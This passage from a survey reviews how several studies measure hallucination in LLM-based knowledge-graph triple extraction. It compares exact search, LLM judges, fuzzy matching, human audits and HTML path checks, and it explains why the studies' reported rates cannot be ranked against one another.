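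In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) measured how large this error can be. They divided Volvo's 2024 annual report into five-sentence chunks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract triples from each. They searched each chunk for the exact subject and object of its triples. If the search failed, a language model judged whether the entity was present in different words.

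| Test | Subject hallucination | Object hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 65.2% | 22.5% |
| Exact search, then a language model judge | 1.6% | 0.24% |

Wesslund and colleagues inspected the entities that the exact search had flagged and found that most were correct but worded differently from the source. Subjects caused more false alarms than objects because the extractor often replaced a pronoun or an unstated subject with a name. Objects were often amounts or dates, which a model can copy exactly. The short chunks probably caused some of the false alarms too, since a company's name may appear only in an earlier chunk.

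The corrected rates depend on the judge, and Wesslund and colleagues checked only ten of its decisions by hand. All ten were correct, but a judge that is wrong up to about a quarter of the time could still get ten in a row right by luck. The judge cleared the subjects of 63.6% of all triples, so if it was wrong on one in ten of those, the true subject rate would be about 8% instead of 1.6%.

### False relations between names that are present

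The judge checked only whether each entity appears in the text, so the correction does not address false relations between entities. Wesslund and colleagues give the example of a sentence that reports net cash as "SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn". In annual reports, the figure in brackets is usually the previous year's. A triple that gives net cash as 27.2 billion fails the test because that number is not in the text, but one that gives 27.5 billion could pass even though it reports the wrong year's figure.

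An extractor can therefore score zero on these measures and still hallucinate, because a zero means only that every name matched the text and every relation was in the ontology. Gemini scored 0% on all three rates for the Volvo report when it used an ontology that a model had built from the same document. It did so again on the first quarter of an annual report from Elekta, a medical technology company. The study also did not measure recall, so an extractor could score well by writing only the most obvious facts.

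*KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) compares relations with the source. It analyses a sentence's grammar to build an ideal graph, in which each noun phrase is a node and each verb is a link, then measures how far the extracted graph departs from it. However, the score mainly reflects omissions and changes of wording, and even handwritten gold triples score between 0.14 and 0.25, where 0 is perfect.

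The formula can also reward an invented relation. If the ideal graph has V verbs and the output has W, the verb part of the score is

(V − W + total dissimilarity of the matched verbs) ÷ 2V

Suppose a sentence has two verbs, and an extractor captures both exactly but adds a third relation that the sentence does not contain. Its score is (2 − 3 + 0) ÷ 4 = −0.25, which is better than the perfect score of 0. The program may prevent negative scores, but the published formula does not penalize the addition.

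### Searching for quoted evidence

*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* also used its string match on quoted passages to measure hallucination by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted a triple as hallucinated if the similarity between the quoted passage and the source paper's text fell below a threshold.

| Similarity threshold, out of 100 | All passages | Excluding passages that explain tables and figures |
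|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75 | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70 | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Most of the failures involved tables and figures because Gemini worked from the original PDF, while the search used text from olmOCR, a program that converts PDFs to text. Gemini and olmOCR can write out the same table differently, so an accurate passage may not match. Excluding these passages removes the false alarms, but the lower rates then don't measure how often Gemini misreads a table.

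In the study's main run, on 2,000 papers, this test was a weak measure of support. Of 28,914 triples that had passed an ontology check, 1,014 (3.5%) failed the search for their passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the passages supported the triples. It accepted 835 of the 1,014 that had failed the search and rejected about 1,470 of the 27,900 that had passed. The search therefore caught only about 180 of the roughly 1,650 triples that the judge rejected, or 11%. The other triples it rejected came with real quotations that, in its judgment, did not support them.

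The judge's rate depended heavily on its instructions. The pipeline also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a different prompt, to filter out triples that their passages did not support. The filter rejected 16.4% of the 27,900 triples, while the judge rejected only 5.3%. The judge's prompt included an instruction to fill in a missing subject or object from its own knowledge, which probably made it more lenient. One passage said that a land model "is upgraded" to CLM4.0 but did not name the larger climate model that contained it. The filter rejected the triple linking the two models, while human annotators accepted it.

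Three annotators with doctorates in related fields checked 1,000 of the extracted triples against their passages. By majority vote, they accepted 79% of the sampled triples that the filter had rejected, so the filter's 16.4% greatly overstates the hallucination rate. They also accepted 625 of the 631 triples that had survived the whole pipeline, or 99.0%. This is better evidence than the judge's 98.96%, because the judge and the filter were the same model.

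### Audits that separate invention from distortion

In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) checked triples by hand rather than with another model. Their system, TRACE-KG, used GPT-5 to extract triples from 25 articles in MINE-1, a benchmark that tests whether a graph preserves the facts in an article. The researchers compared the subject, relation and object of 64 triples with the passage the system had cited for each.

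| Judgment | Subjects | Relations | Objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 57 | 51 | 57 | 165 |
| Broader than the source | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Distorted | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Invented | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Distortion was twice as common as invention, and six of the eight distortions were in the relation. Searching the source for just the subject and object would miss these six errors. The numbers are small, but they fit the other evidence that the relation is the hardest part of a triple to extract correctly and to check.

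The sample overrepresents failed checks, so the table does not show how often TRACE-KG makes these errors in general. Half of the 64 triples came from cases in which the graph had failed to support a fact from the article, but only 8.6% of the benchmark's checks on these articles failed. All four invented elements were in that half. If the sampled triples were typical of each group, weighting the two halves by how often checks failed and succeeded would give about 0.4% of elements invented and 2.4% distorted.

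Counting elements also gives a lower error rate than counting triples. Of the 192 elements, 27 (14%) were not fully supported. Between 13 and 27 of the 64 triples (20% to 42%) contained at least one of these elements, depending on how often several occurred in the same triple.

The rate was much lower for the web research system in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, where 0.65% of 6,014 triples were not grounded in the evidence. But the study doesn't report whether people or a model made these judgments, or whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 extracted the triples.

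The evidence also included summaries written by a language model. If a summary misreported a page, a triple that repeated the mistake could still count as grounded. Later searches confirmed many of the triples that the evidence did not directly state, and the study treats this as a partial defense of them. However, a confirmed triple may still be unfaithful to its original source.

### Empty records on web pages

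*NEXT-EVAL* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2025) uses "hallucination rate" quite differently. The task is to find repeated records on a web page, such as the products in an online shop. The model gives the path to each piece of text in the page's HTML instead of writing out the text, such as a product's name or price. A program can then use the path to look up the text. For example, `/html/body/ul/li[2]/span` leads to the second item in a list.

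The model therefore can't output a made-up product or price, but it can output a path that matches nothing on the page. A record is empty if none of its paths match the page, and the hallucination rate is the share of pages for which the model returns at least one empty record. Kim and colleagues tested a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 164 pages, each in three formats.

| Input format | Pages with an empty record | F1 | Average length in tokens |
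|---|---|---|---|
| HTML with most attributes removed | 91% | 10.1% | 86,084 |
| Nested JSON | 60% | 40.5% | 34,107 |
| Flat list of paths and their text | 3% | 95.7% | 116,698 |

With HTML, the model has to work out each path by counting elements, and it can easily miscount in a long list. The flat list already gives the path beside each piece of text, so the model only has to copy it. The fall from 91% to 3% shows that the input format can prevent most invented paths, though the flat list makes the prompt longer. The fall doesn't show that the model became more faithful to the pages' content.

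The measure also misses some serious errors. Suppose a list has 40 products and the model writes a path to item 41 for a price. That path matches nothing on the page, and if the record has no other path that is valid, the record counts as a hallucination. If the model instead writes the path to the next product's price, the record is wrong but not empty, so the error lowers F1 without changing the hallucination rate. MDR, an older program that looks for repeated patterns in HTML, had a hallucination rate of 0% and an F1 of only 8.3%.

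Counting whole pages makes the rate sensitive to page length. The test pages average 75 records. If every page had exactly that many, and each record had an independent 3.2% chance of being empty, 91% of pages would contain at least one empty record. The low F1 with HTML suggests that the model's errors were much more widespread than in this example, but the page rate alone could not show that.

Newer models may be better at working out paths from HTML. The 0.65% from *A Tale of Two Graphs* is more recent, but it comes from web research and concerns facts in the text of pages, so it can't show whether models have improved at this task.

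### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table puts one rate from each of five studies side by side.

| Source text | Extractor | Rate | What the rate counts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's annual report | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.6% | Triples whose subject is not in the text | Exact search, then a language model |
| Climate-science papers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.74% | Triples whose quoted passage is not in the paper | Fuzzy string match |
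| MINE-1 articles | GPT-5 | 2.1% | Invented subjects, relations and objects | People |
| Evidence from web research | GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 | 0.65% | Triples with no grounding | Not stated |
| Web pages as flat lists | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 3% | Pages with at least one empty record | Program |

Ranking these systems by their rates would be meaningless, because changing the test can alter the result more than changing the model does. In the climate study, the rate for nearly the same set of triples was 3.5% when a program searched for the quotation, 5.3% when the judge assessed it and 16.4% when the filter did. Searching a whole page instead of one sentence will also lower the rate for the same output, because the search will find more of the names.

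Even results on the same benchmark can be hard to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues reported hallucination rates below 20% in most domains of Text2KGBench. Gemini's rate on the Volvo report was much lower, at 1.6%, but only after a language model had cleared most of the subjects that the exact search flagged. Without that step, the rate would have been 65.2%.

Some studies measure related quantities under other names. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) reports an "extra rate", the share of extracted triples that match no gold triple. It doesn't treat these triples as errors, since the text may contain facts that the gold data omit. Apple's audits of ODKE+, by contrast, measure factual accuracy.

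A report that allowed a fair comparison would state:

- how the researchers chose the triples, ideally at random from everything the extractor wrote, including its output for text with no facts
- which model and prompt produced the triples
- how much of the source the judges saw, and whether they could use outside knowledge
- which inferences counted as support, with separate figures for additions, distortions and schema violations
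- who the judges were, and how often they agreed
- how many unsupported triples the extractor wrote per 1,000 sentences, and what share of the supported facts it found

The last item shows whether an extractor lowered its hallucination rate simply by writing less.

A comparison of two extractors should use the same judges and the same text, and the judges should not know which extractor wrote each triple. The sample has to be large enough to detect the difference of interest. If judges find 40 unsupported triples in a random sample of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 3% and 5%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.5% and 1% would require about 4,700 triples from each extractor.
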